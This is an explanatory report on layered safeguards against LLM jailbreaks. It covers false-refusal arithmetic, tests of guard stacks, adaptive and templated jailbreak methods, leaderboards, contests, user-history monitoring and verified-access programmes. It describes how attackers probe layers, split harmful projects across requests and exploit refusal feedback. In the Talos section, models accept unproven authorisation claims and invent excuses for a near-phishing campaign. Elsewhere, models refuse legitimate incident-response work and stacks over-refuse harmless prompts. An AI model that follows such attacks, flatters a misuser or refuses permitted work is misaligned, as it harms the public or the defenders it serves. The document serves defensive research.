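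The test favoured the defenders by letting the pipeline refuse 15% of harmless prompts, far more than would be acceptable in a real product. But the pipeline was weaker than a commercial system in other ways. Its classifiers were small, lacked special training data like Anthropic's, and read only complete replies. A streaming classifier would be harder to attack in some ways, but it might let through the beginning of a harmful reply before stopping it.

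McKenzie and colleagues recommend several changes:

- **Make all refusals look alike.** The protected model can write the refusal even when a classifier blocked the prompt.
- **Run the remaining stages after a flag.** Otherwise a fast refusal reveals that an early layer caused it.
- **Keep the safeguard models private.** Developers should not publish them, or close relatives of them, or offer them as a separate moderation service.
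- **Make the safeguards different from public models.** A developer can train them on private data or start from an unpublished model.

The first two changes add fairly little overhead because most services flag few prompts, but uniform refusals make it harder for legitimate users to find out why the system blocked them. If a company uses a downloadable guard model, attackers can practise on the same model, though the company can train its own copy further on private examples.

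Hiding which layer blocked a prompt removes the feedback that the stage-by-stage attack relied on, but the underlying weaknesses remain. The attack developed on another pipeline succeeded a third of the time without that information, and in the test by Bayoumi and colleagues, hiding the model's replies from the attacker helped little. Restricting accounts after repeated flags should also help, because working through the layers on a live service takes many blocked attempts.

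### How false refusals add up

If any layer can block a prompt, every layer adds its own false alarms. For n layers with false refusal rates f₁ to fₙ that fail independently, the share of harmless prompts that at least one layer refuses is:

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₙ)

If five layers each refuse 1% of harmless prompts, and do so independently, together they refuse 4.9%. Correlation helps here, because layers that refuse the same harmless prompts refuse fewer in total. A developer who adds a very different layer to catch new attacks may therefore find that it also refuses new kinds of harmless prompts.

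When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards separately, at least one refused 60% of the matched harmless prompts. The formula for independent layers gives 81%, so the refusals overlapped. Some overlap was inevitable, because each safeguard's rate includes the 8% of prompts that Vicuna refused by itself. But the assembled stack refused 83 of the 100 prompts, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. The refusal prompt and the voting method both change what the model receives, and together they caused refusals that neither caused separately. On a sample of 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, the stack refused 398, while Vicuna alone refused 16%.

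Alotaibi and Ahmed set the middle probe to block 1% of ordinary instructions, but it blocked 26% of the matched harmless prompts. Those prompts are harder than ordinary traffic, but the result also shows how badly a threshold can transfer. A cascade like Anthropic's avoids some of this build-up of false positives, because neither classifier can block an exchange alone.

Besides refusing safe requests, a layer can lower the model's accuracy and take more resources to run. In tests by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, Self-Defend, which has the model reflect on a request before answering, was usually the best defence at stopping unsafe requests. On Mistral-7B, it cut the share of unsafe requests answered from 28% to 1%. However, it refused more than half of the safe XSTest prompts on Gemma 2, and it lowered accuracy on exam questions in subjects such as health and law. A perplexity filter had little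 effect on accuracy. SmoothLLM took the most resources to run of the eleven defences.

### What two models from 2023 can show

Alotaibi and Ahmed deliberately chose a weakly protected model, because researchers can study joint failures only if the layers sometimes fail. On Llama 2, the first attack succeeded on only about 15% of goals even without a safeguard, and the correlation between separate runs varied from 0.17 to 0.50, too widely for a useful comparison between pairs. After two runs, no pair seemed to exceed the level of the undefended model, but the third run overturned that conclusion.

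With all seven layers, none of 300 attempts on Llama 2 succeeded. But Llama 2 refused half of the matched harmless prompts even without safeguards, and the seven layers together refused all of them. Without the guard model, the attack success rate was 0.063, slightly higher than the 0.053 for the refusal prompt alone and well above the 0.013 predicted from the separate tests. So predictions from separate tests underestimated the attack success rate on both models.

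The study's numbers should not be applied to current products. Both models had about 7 billion parameters, every attack used a single message, and most of the safeguards were much simpler than the classifiers that large laboratories train. The method also works worst on strong safeguards, which rarely fail and so provide little data about joint failure. Errors by the automated grader are a smaller concern. A human annotator judged many of the most doubtful replies, and using those judgments raised attack success by at most 0.06 for any safeguard, which is too little to affect the difference between 0.03 and 0.74.

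### The case for layering anyway

Layering can still help when failures are positively correlated, though the argument for it is weaker. In the worked example with a ρ of 0.5, the second layer reduced the share of missed attacks from 10% to 5.5%. Dung and Mai argue that no known technique is reliable enough to use alone when a failure could be catastrophic, so the alternative to an imperfect stack is a single imperfect layer. They recommend prioritising techniques that fail in different circumstances, even if those techniques fail more often.

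McKenzie and colleagues also defend layering. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), their summary for general readers, they write that it "remains a sound principle". Their pipeline stopped all the existing attacks on the most dangerous questions. Even the stage-by-stage attack succeeded less often against it than the best existing attack did against the undefended model.

Luo and Han's *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) provides the most extensive evidence in favour. They began with 19 attacks and 15 defences, then tested combinations against the five attacks that best represented the others. The table gives the three combinations they recommend. They measured attack success on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and the quality of ordinary answers on three newer models.

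| Stack | Reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two input guards, a safety reminder and three output guards | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 s |
| Two input guards and two output guards | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 s |
| Two small input guards | 86.7% | −9.6% | none |

The stack with four guards gives a rough measure of independence. On their own, its two input guards left 17.7% of the original attack success, and its two output guards left 16.3%. If the two pairs failed independently, the full stack would have left 2.9%. It left 5.4%, nearly twice as much, though only about a third of what either pair left. The calculation is approximate because the figures are averages over five attacks.

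The stacks also worked on two small models from 2026, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, where they reduced attack success by 85% to 100%. They wrongly refused 1.2% to 8.0% of the safe XSTest prompts, up from none without the safeguards. These rates are much lower than those of Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven-layer stack, so choosing layers carefully can keep false refusals fairly low.

However, Luo and Han chose attacks that had succeeded against undefended models and did not adapt them to the stacks. Their results are good evidence that layers stop attacks already in circulation. They are much weaker evidence that layers stop an attacker who studies the stack, since McKenzie and colleagues' pipeline had also looked perfect until someone designed an attack for it.

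## Which layers reduced attacks in tests of whole systems

Testers can measure what one layer contributes by running the same attacks on the same system with and without it. Bayoumi and colleagues came close to this with two small open models and an attacker who adapted to the defence. Most outside testers of commercial products can't do this, because they send prompts to the finished product and see only the final reply. They can find out which product is harder to attack, but not which layer is responsible.

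### Three layers on two open models

Bayoumi and colleagues protected Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with two input layers and an output check. One input layer was spotlighting, which here used delimiters to mark the user's message as data. The other was a self-reminder placed after the message. For the output check, the model reviewed its own reply in a new conversation that did not include the prompt.

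The table gives the attack success rate on 300 harmful requests. The fixed test used one prepared prompt per request, and the adaptive test allowed up to ten attempts per request.

| Defence | Qwen, fixed | Qwen, adaptive | Llama, fixed | Llama, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
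| Both input layers | 18.3% | not tested | 6.0% | not tested |
| Both input layers and output check | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

To get the figures for the two input layers, the researchers saved every reply that the output check blocked and graded it later. This isolates the effect of the check well, because the figures with and without it come from the same replies. The check stopped 26 of the 55 harmful replies that reached it on Qwen and 6 of 18 on Llama.

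Adding the self-reminder to spotlighting lowered attack success by only two percentage points on Qwen and one on Llama. Bayoumi and colleagues explain that both input layers depend on the model obeying an instruction about how to read the prompt, whereas the output check does not. Their direct evidence that the two layers share a weakness is modest. Of the requests on which the adaptive attacker beat spotlighting on Qwen, 73% also succeeded against the self-reminder. If the layers had failed independently, the figure would have been 60%, because the attacker beat the self-reminder on 60% of all requests. The correlation is about 0.3, probably in part because some requests are easier than others, as Alotaibi and Ahmed found.

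The full stack also did best against the adaptive attacker, who still succeeded on 45.0% of requests on Qwen and 11.7% on Llama. These figures don't show how much the output check contributed, because the researchers never ran the adaptive attack on the two input layers without it. On Llama, the full stack beat the self-reminder alone by less than five percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

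The fixed test was also a poor guide to which single layer to choose for Llama. The self-reminder and spotlighting did equally well on it, but the adaptive attacker beat spotlighting about twice as often as it beat the self-reminder. Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that an attacker with several attempts can persuade a model to stop treating a message as data, but has less to argue against when the model is given a plain statement of its safety obligations.

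### Which layers refused legitimate requests

The full stack wrongly refused 49 of the 250 safe XSTest prompts on Qwen and 64 on Llama. Bayoumi and colleagues recorded which of these refusals came from the output check. Subtracting those refusals, and the number each model made without safeguards, from the totals shows roughly how much each part contributed.

| Source of false refusals | Qwen | Llama |
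|---|---|---|
| The model without safeguards | 24 | 20 |
| Added by the two input layers | 9 | 40 |
| Added by the output check | 16 | 4 |
| Total | 49 | 64 |

Bayoumi and colleagues conclude that the input layers cause most of the refusals of legitimate requests. This is true for Llama. For Qwen, it is true only if the input layers' total includes the 24 refusals that the model would have made anyway. The output check caused 16 of the 25 refusals that the stack added on Qwen.

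The value of each layer depends on the model. In the fixed test on Qwen, the input layers lowered attack success by about 16 percentage points and raised false refusals by about 4, while the output check lowered attack success by about 9 points and raised false refusals by about 6. On Llama, the input layers lowered attack success by about 16 points but raised false refusals by 16, and the output check had little effect on either measure. Developers would therefore have to repeat the measurement on the model they plan to use. This takes little compute, since attacking one request took about four minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

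To spare legitimate users, an earlier version of the stack applied paraphrasing and spotlighting only to prompts that a classifier flagged as suspicious. This classifier, which the researchers call a risk gate, cleared 116 of the 300 harmful prompts, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks on that version. Attack success on Qwen was 26.3% in the fixed test, higher than with spotlighting applied to every prompt. The researchers removed the gate. The screener in a cascade can fail in the same way, so it needs a very low threshold like the one Anthropic chose.

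### Extra attempts helped more than reading the replies

Compared with a fixed set of prompts, an adaptive attacker gets more attempts and can use information from the replies. To separate the effects of these two advantages, Bayoumi and colleagues repeated the attack on Qwen with 100 of the requests, but told the attacker only that each attempt had failed.

| Requests on which the attack succeeded, out of 100 | No safeguards | Full stack |
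|---|---|---|
| One fixed prompt | 33 | 11 |
| Ten attempts, replies hidden | 70 | 41 |
| Ten attempts, replies visible | 72 | 48 |

Most of the increase came from the extra attempts. Letting the attacker see the replies added seven successes against the full stack. That could be chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real benefit. The attacker was a small model, Mistral-7B, and a more capable one might use the replies more effectively.

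This result is consistent with McKenzie and colleagues' advice to make all refusals look alike, because the attacker in this test rewrote its prompt after each failure and did not attack the layers one at a time.

### A deployed model with its classifiers switched off

OpenAI has allowed one outside group, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, to compare versions of a commercial model with different safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the tests, which SecureBio ran in October and November. All the versions used the same underlying model, but some had OpenAI's full production safeguards, and one had the biological classifiers around the model disabled, so that only the model's own training could make it refuse.

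The versions with production safeguards refused every request in a set related to evading biological screening, while an early version without the classifiers rarely refused. The same test had not exposed this weakness in an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

Testers with access only to the production version would have seen the same perfect result before and after the change. But in the early version, the classifiers provided nearly all the protection on this task, so an attacker who got past them would have met little resistance from the model. The update restored the second layer. The result covers one task and measures refusals rather than resistance to jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how much the second layer would slow a determined attacker.

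Outsiders can sometimes infer which layer produced a refusal. *RefusalBench*, which tested 18 leading models on biological research prompts, found that 99.8% of Anthropic's outright refusals carried the same reason code. The paper therefore attributes these refusals mainly to the route by which users reach the model, rather than to the model's parameters. A shared reason code is weaker evidence than a test with the classifiers switched off, but anyone with ordinary access can collect it.

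### FAR.AI's comparison of four products

In July 2026, the research non-profit FAR.AI attacked the leading models of four companies through their public APIs (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers collected 67 components of known jailbreaks, such as ways of framing or disguising a request, and adapted them so that the companies were less likely to have blocked the exact wording. Software then combined the components at random into 1,000 attack templates, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500.

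The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To limit the cost, the researchers tested the templates in three stages:

1. They tried each template on eight requests per domain and kept it for that domain if it worked on at least half.
2. They tried the remaining templates on 24 new requests per domain, again keeping those that worked on at least half.
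3. They ran the survivors on all 72 requests in the domain. A template that worked on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak.

The cost figures in the table estimate what an attacker with FAR.AI's software would spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search. The lower limit for the two stronger models comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

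| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random templates | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert templates | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's templates worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, although the expert had not tailored them to any model. The predecessors of the two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also resisted every template.

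Universal jailbreaks may still exist despite the zeros. With none in 1,000 random templates, the true share could still be as high as about 0.3%. The components allow more than 100 million combinations, so that would mean hundreds of thousands of working jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues also left out every method that finds attacks by repeatedly querying the target. They recognise that such methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models, but running them on so many requests would have cost too much.

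The automated grader's errors made the definition of a universal jailbreak stricter than it looks. Checked against human labels, the grader missed 23.6% of successful replies and counted 2.3% of failed ones as successes. If those rates applied equally to every template, a template that always worked would score about 76%, barely above the threshold. In biology, where the grader missed a third of successes, the same template would score about 67% and would not count. Among the expert templates, Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks in biology and Grok 4.5 had none, though some strong templates may have fallen just short on Grok 4.5. The grader's errors are too small to explain the gap between hundreds of jailbreaks and none.

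### What the leaderboard can say about layers

FAR.AI used the same set of attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires a model to have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of these attacks reliably gets practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard is deliberately modest, and passing it shows only that a model resists attacks prepared in advance. A company that fails has left open weaknesses that competitors have already addressed with publicly described methods.

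Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. Anthropic deployed its first constitutional classifiers on a new model in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced a multilayered defence that July. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the two companies may also have trained their models better to refuse and nobody tested those models without the classifiers. Google had deployed probes in public versions of Gemini by January 2026, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly. Either the probes didn't cover these requests or they missed many attacks, and the leaderboard doesn't show which.

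The researchers recommend input and output filters, probes, and training models to prioritise the developer's instructions. They also suggest monitoring the private reasoning that many models write before they reply, where a harmful plan may appear in plain text even if the final answer is encoded. These recommendations draw on the researchers' experience of attacking models and on defences that companies have deployed. The leaderboard did not measure how much any of the recommended measures helps.

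The test also did not measure false refusals, because every request was harmful. This omission matters for Claude Fable 5, which FAR.AI tested before Anthropic narrowed its biology safeguards in August. The result of zero therefore applies to a stricter version than the one available afterwards.

*RefusalBench* measures how well models distinguish hazardous prompts from harmless ones, using Youden's J, the share of hazardous prompts refused minus the share of harmless prompts refused. A model that refuses everything scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although it ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's score was 65% lower than earlier versions' scores. Grok 4.20's score, together with FAR.AI's results for later versions of Grok, suggests that a model can be good at distinguishing hazardous from harmless requests when they are plainly worded and still be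 easy to jailbreak.

### Newer models and changing products

Companies have released several models since FAR.AI's tests. Gray Swan, a company that organises public red-teaming contests, runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
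| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

OpenAI's models did better in both domains, but the gap is much narrower than in FAR.AI's results. One test measures single successful replies, while the other measures whether a method works on three quarters of a domain, which is far harder to achieve. Even with a 2.9% success rate per attempt, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 24 independent attempts.

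Gray Swan's latest contest, held from 16 to 27 November 2026, let participants adapt their attacks. In total, 4,508 people took part and sent 5.7 million messages, and about a quarter of them broke a model at least once. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

FAR.AI's ranking of Grok may already be out of date. In July, F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security company, gave Grok 4.3 a security score of 16.25 and Claude Sonnet 5 a score of 93.08. Its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* now list Grok 4.7 High at 93.31. If the scoring hasn't changed, this is a very large improvement, but we can't tell from a single score whether it came from better training or from new layers.

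A product's safeguards can also change while its name stays the same. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests of models from ten developers, using 542 biology prompts at different levels of risk. Most results were stable between early October and early November, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57%. Comparisons of products should therefore give test dates as well as model names.

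Comparisons can also mix systems with different layers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, giving more weight to the refusals. The company tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever safeguards run there, and runs open models itself, without safety classifiers. This reflects what attackers can realistically use, since anyone who downloads a model can leave out the classifiers. But when a closed model scores higher than an open one, the index doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the classifiers and how much from the model's training.

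### The hours that experts needed

The UK AI Security Institute's expert red-teamers adapt their attacks to each system, and by December 2025 they had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold increase in the effort needed to break two models released six months apart. For biological misuse, the older model took 10 minutes to break with a publicly known method, which obtained answers to 98% of the harmful requests. The newer model took more than seven hours and required a new method, which obtained answers to 89%.

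AISI also made three comparisons in which one factor differed.

| Comparison | Easier to jailbreak | Harder to jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Two recent models from different companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
| The same model, other misuse and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| An open model and a well-defended closed model | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The comparison within one model is the most informative about safeguards, because the company, the model's general ability and the red team stay the same. But the 30-fold difference doesn't isolate the effect of a classifier, because the developer may also have trained the model more thoroughly on biology, and AISI points out that subjects with few legitimate uses are easier to defend.

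AISI believes that the gains come mainly from companies' investment in safeguards rather than from more capable models. It compared models' scores on the GPQA science questions with their resistance to attacks from a public contest on AI agents. The two were weakly related, with an R² of 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of the red team acknowledges a slight positive trend but calls it small compared with the 40-fold improvement.

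This is good evidence that capability alone does not make a model secure. The evidence that investment matters is less direct, because the comparison did not measure what companies spent. AISI bases that conclusion on its work with developers and on the timing of the improvements, which followed new safety training, extra monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks. Several of these changes coincided, so the timing cannot show how much each contributed.

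The increase in hours also applies only to the methods the red team had at the time. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Testing with FAR.AI's prepared templates could not have revealed such a weakness in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

### A contest for people learning to attack AI

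Hack The Box and HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security researchers, ran a ten-day contest that resembles the exercises in security courses. *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* (b3rt0ll0 z4nn, 2025) reports that 504 people registered and 217 were active. The 11 challenges involved making a model produce forbidden output or reveal protected data. Success averaged about 82.5% on the output challenges and 74.6% on the data challenges.

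Completion fell from 98.2% on the introductory challenge to 34.1% on the last, which had several steps. b3rt0ll0 z4nn concludes that "layered defenses still win". The figures don't establish this, because the last challenge also came at the end of the contest, demanded more work and was meant to be harder. To measure the effect of layering, the organisers would have had to give similar participants the same challenge with some layers removed.

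The contest is more useful as evidence about particular filters. Participants routinely got past pattern-matching filters by changing the format or encoding of their text, which supports GWU's advice to treat such filters as protection against easy attempts only. About a third of the active participants solved every challenge, including the layered one. Stopping the other two thirds would benefit a business worried about casual misuse, but it would not be enough against the gravest misuse, because one successful participant can share a working method with everyone else.

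## What a single message does not show: who is asking and what came before

A filter, guard model or probe usually judges a single exchange, without information about who sent the prompt or what that person asked earlier. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request for working code to attack a published flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. A security team needs such code to test its repair, while a criminal needs it to break in. GPT-5.5 refuses the request under its standard safeguards but writes the code under the looser ones OpenAI gives verified defenders. A better classifier couldn't determine which response is right, because both users may send the same words.

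A harmful project can also consist of requests that all look harmless. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes the person who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. The attacker had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but not how to build a bomb. A sports shooter or a tourist could ask the same questions. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) distinguishes this kind of misuse from a jailbreak because no single answer has to break the rules.

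### Prompt logs that criminals left behind

In August 2026, the threat research group at Cisco, a network equipment and security company, published a study of how criminals use AI. Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini save records of users' prompts on the computers where they run. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the researchers obtained records that criminals had accidentally exposed online.

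In the logs, Cisco Talos found that many users said they owned the target or had permission to test it, and the model often accepted this without proof. Others split a project across several sessions and files so that no single request revealed its purpose. Talos found no elaborate encoding or other sophisticated tricks.

In one case, a model warned the operator of a bulk-mail campaign that the messages were close to phishing, because the recipients had never signed up to the service. The operator replied that they were former users, and the model withdrew its objection and invented an explanation for file names that suggested otherwise. In another case, the operators of an attack toolkit called Hephaestus divided the work among more than a dozen AI agents, none of which had the full objective. Talos found little or no sign that the models resisted.

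Evidence of a user's intentions can also arrive too late. One novice said they were testing a home network's protection, and a model supplied a basic tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model began to object when later messages showed that the user controlled nearly 2,000 Android TVs, but by then the user had the tool.

Models sometimes required proof of authorisation. One refused to test a company's systems without either a written description of the authorised work or a link to a bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. In other conversations, a claim such as "my own server" was enough to get help.

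The sample includes only people careless enough to expose their files, so it probably misses more careful criminals, who may use more sophisticated techniques. People who gave up after a refusal would also have left less for the researchers to find. Talos doesn't report what share of harmful requests the models refused, and it couldn't always tell a criminal from a legitimate tester. The logs are therefore good evidence that simple claims sometimes work, but they can't show how often. They also mainly concern cybercrime, and provide little evidence about the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons.

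Cisco has a commercial interest in the study's conclusions. Nick Biasini, a senior technical leader at Talos, told Axios that companies shouldn't trust the safeguards in models and should build their own, which Cisco's products help them do. Cisco is also a partner in OpenAI's programme for defenders. These interests are a reason for caution about the study's advice, but less so about the individual cases, which the researchers document in detail.

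### Monitoring a user's history

A developer can examine a user's requests together to look for a project divided among them. Brown and colleagues tested this with one set of hazardous technical questions that leading models refuse and another set of related questions that they answer. A language model split each question into smaller ones. Llama Guard 3 could barely tell which set a smaller question came from, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Training it on similar examples raised the figure to 0.76.

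The researchers then built a monitor that works on each user's history:

1. The retrained guard model scores every prompt for harm.
2. The software stores up to 30 of the user's highest-scoring prompts.
3. When the user sends a new prompt, a second model reads the stored prompts together and judges whether the user is harmful. If so, the service refuses further requests.

Storing the most suspicious prompts works better than storing the latest ones. Suppose a user has sent 400 prompts, and 20 of them, evenly spread, belong to a harmful project. The latest 100 prompts include only about five of those, while a store of the 30 most suspicious prompts can include all 20 if the guard model ranks them highly enough.

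With the 8B guard model as the second model, the monitor raised the area under the curve only from 0.76 to 0.79. With Llama 3 70B, the area rose from 0.71 to 0.86, probably because a more capable model is better at recognising a pattern across many prompts. Even at 0.86, the monitor would score a random harmless user above a random harmful one 14% of the time. Brown and colleagues also found that false positives rose considerably when a harmful user's history was mostly harmless.

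The monitor works only if the provider can link a person's requests. *TwinGate* (2026) presents a defence for traffic that the provider can't trace to individual users, and reports that it substantially outperforms single-request checks and earlier monitors that use history. But *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* argues that the value of any such monitor depends on how much of the interaction it has access to. Thirty students who ask related questions from their own accounts may produce the same record as one person with thirty accounts, in which case a monitor has to flag both or neither.

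### Counting flags, limiting requests and banning accounts

Monitoring many requests together also helps against jailbreaks. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's automated search for universal jailbreaks, which got past leading classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI. The finished attack is hard to recognise in a single exchange, but developing it triggers many flags, so Davies and colleagues recommend adding a monitor that looks for suspicious patterns across many exchanges.

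The researchers used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* says the repeated flags would probably have got an ordinary account banned. The result therefore shows a weakness in classifiers that judge one exchange at a time, but doesn't measure the whole set of defences that an ordinary attacker would face. Monitoring is also much less useful once a jailbreak has been developed, since someone who receives it may use it without setting off many flags.

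Rate limits slow a search for jailbreaks. If a search needs 100,000 attempts and an account can send 1,000 requests a day, the search takes 100 days. But a limit does little against criminals who use an assistant much as other programmers do. In two sessions that Talos studied, the assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions for a single operator. A limit low enough to prevent that could also interrupt developers who give their assistants long tasks.

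A rule that bans accounts after repeated flags could ban most of a legitimate security team while rarely affecting ordinary users. Suppose a service bans an account after three flags. If each exchange has a 0.05% chance of a false flag, the rate Anthropic measured for its production system, about two users in a million would reach three flags within 50 exchanges. If the service flagged security staff at 12.2%, the refusal rate in the competition that *Defensive Refusal Bias* examined, about 95% of them would reach three flags within 50 exchanges. The comparison is rough because it treats flags as independent and a model's refusal isn't the same as a classifier's flag.

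A milder response is to tighten the safeguards for suspicious accounts. For its Astra model, OpenAI refuses a broader range of risky requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and its monitors examine more of the context around those users' requests.

### Time to bypass and time to respond

Attackers eventually get past most classifiers, so the speed of repair matters too. *AI Cyber League*, AI Village's guide to a contest in defending and attacking AI systems, recommends that developers track time to bypass, the expected time attackers need to find a reliable way past a defence, and time to respond, the time the defender then takes to react.

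Suppose attackers need time B to find a bypass, the developer needs time R to close it, and the attackers then start again. The share of the time during which they have a working bypass is:

R / (B + R)

The UK AI Security Institute's experts needed about seven hours to jailbreak one well-defended model. If the developer took a day to fix each such jailbreak, attackers with the same skill would have a working one 77% of the time. Doubling the time needed to find a jailbreak would lower this to 63%, while cutting the time to fix it to one hour would lower it to 13%. Real attackers don't work continuously, and each fix may make the next jailbreak harder to find, but these estimates show why many hours of resistance provide little protection if fixes are slow.

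AI Village says that noticing a bypass is the hardest part, and that mature companies spend far more on detection than on building models. Once a company notices a bypass, it can block the known attack with a simple list, then retrain the classifier to recognise variations. Teams practise this in the contest, where each runs a moderation service for two hours and receives about 500 messages a minute, most of them harmless, while other teams invent new attacks. In contrast, TCM Security's course ends with a single automated scan of the completed defences.

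Developers also need to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. Anthropic has drafted a scale that scores cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily they can turn it into a working attack and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, even if it looks impressive.

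A quick repair can make a classifier stricter than necessary. Poireault reports that the US government lifted its export controls on Claude Fable 5 after 19 days, though that timing depended on a political decision as well as on engineering. Anthropic's new classifier blocked nearly all uses of the jailbreak that had led to the controls, but The Decoder reports that it also flagged more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging.

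### Wider access for verified users

If the text can't show who is asking, a company can check the user's identity separately. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI's programme as a shift away from restricting what models do and towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced a similar system with three tiers, compared with two in OpenAI's programme, which is now called Daybreak.

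| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis and checks on vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, and development of attack tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
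| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis and checks on repairs |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attacks and development of exploits |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the guide for applicants, sets a target of two days for decisions on Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though Red Team Access decisions currently take longer. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Individual applicants must show an identity document and may have to take a live selfie. OpenAI also checks the identity of individual applicants and requires them to sign in with a physical security key.

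The sign-in rules matter because a verified account is valuable to a thief. Axios reports that some of the criminals in the Talos study appeared to be using stolen company accounts. From 15 December 2026, even Anthropic's lowest tier will require phishing-resistant sign-in and will no longer accept long-lived access keys for software.

Verification loosens the safeguards but doesn't remove them. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier, and warns that the safeguards may still block approved users' permitted work. The most capable general model may also stay restricted for verified users. For example, users with Daybreak Blue still get the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, and only Daybreak Red loosens them.

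An identity check also doesn't prove that a particular task is legitimate. A real security firm could attack a system without the owner's permission. Anthropic asks some applicants to confirm that each test is authorised in advance, but it still partly has to trust them. Such a promise is more useful than the claims in the Talos logs because Anthropic knows who made it, keeps records and can withdraw access. Verified access therefore works best together with monitoring.

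### Defenders whom the safeguards blocked

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which let them do in hours what would usually take days. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which included real attack commands from the logs. According to Fortune (2026), the staff tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work".

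The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers. This also kept the attackers' data, and the stolen passwords and keys in the logs, inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident, but says its experience isn't an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

Anthropic's published policy treats log analysis and incident response as benign, so the blocks were false positives under that policy. They forced the team to find another model while it was dealing with an intrusion. Verified access would help only defenders who had applied beforehand, and the SANS Institute says that almost everyone is outside such programmes. TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* reports that thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces use Daybreak, but they are a small share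 of the people who maintain software.

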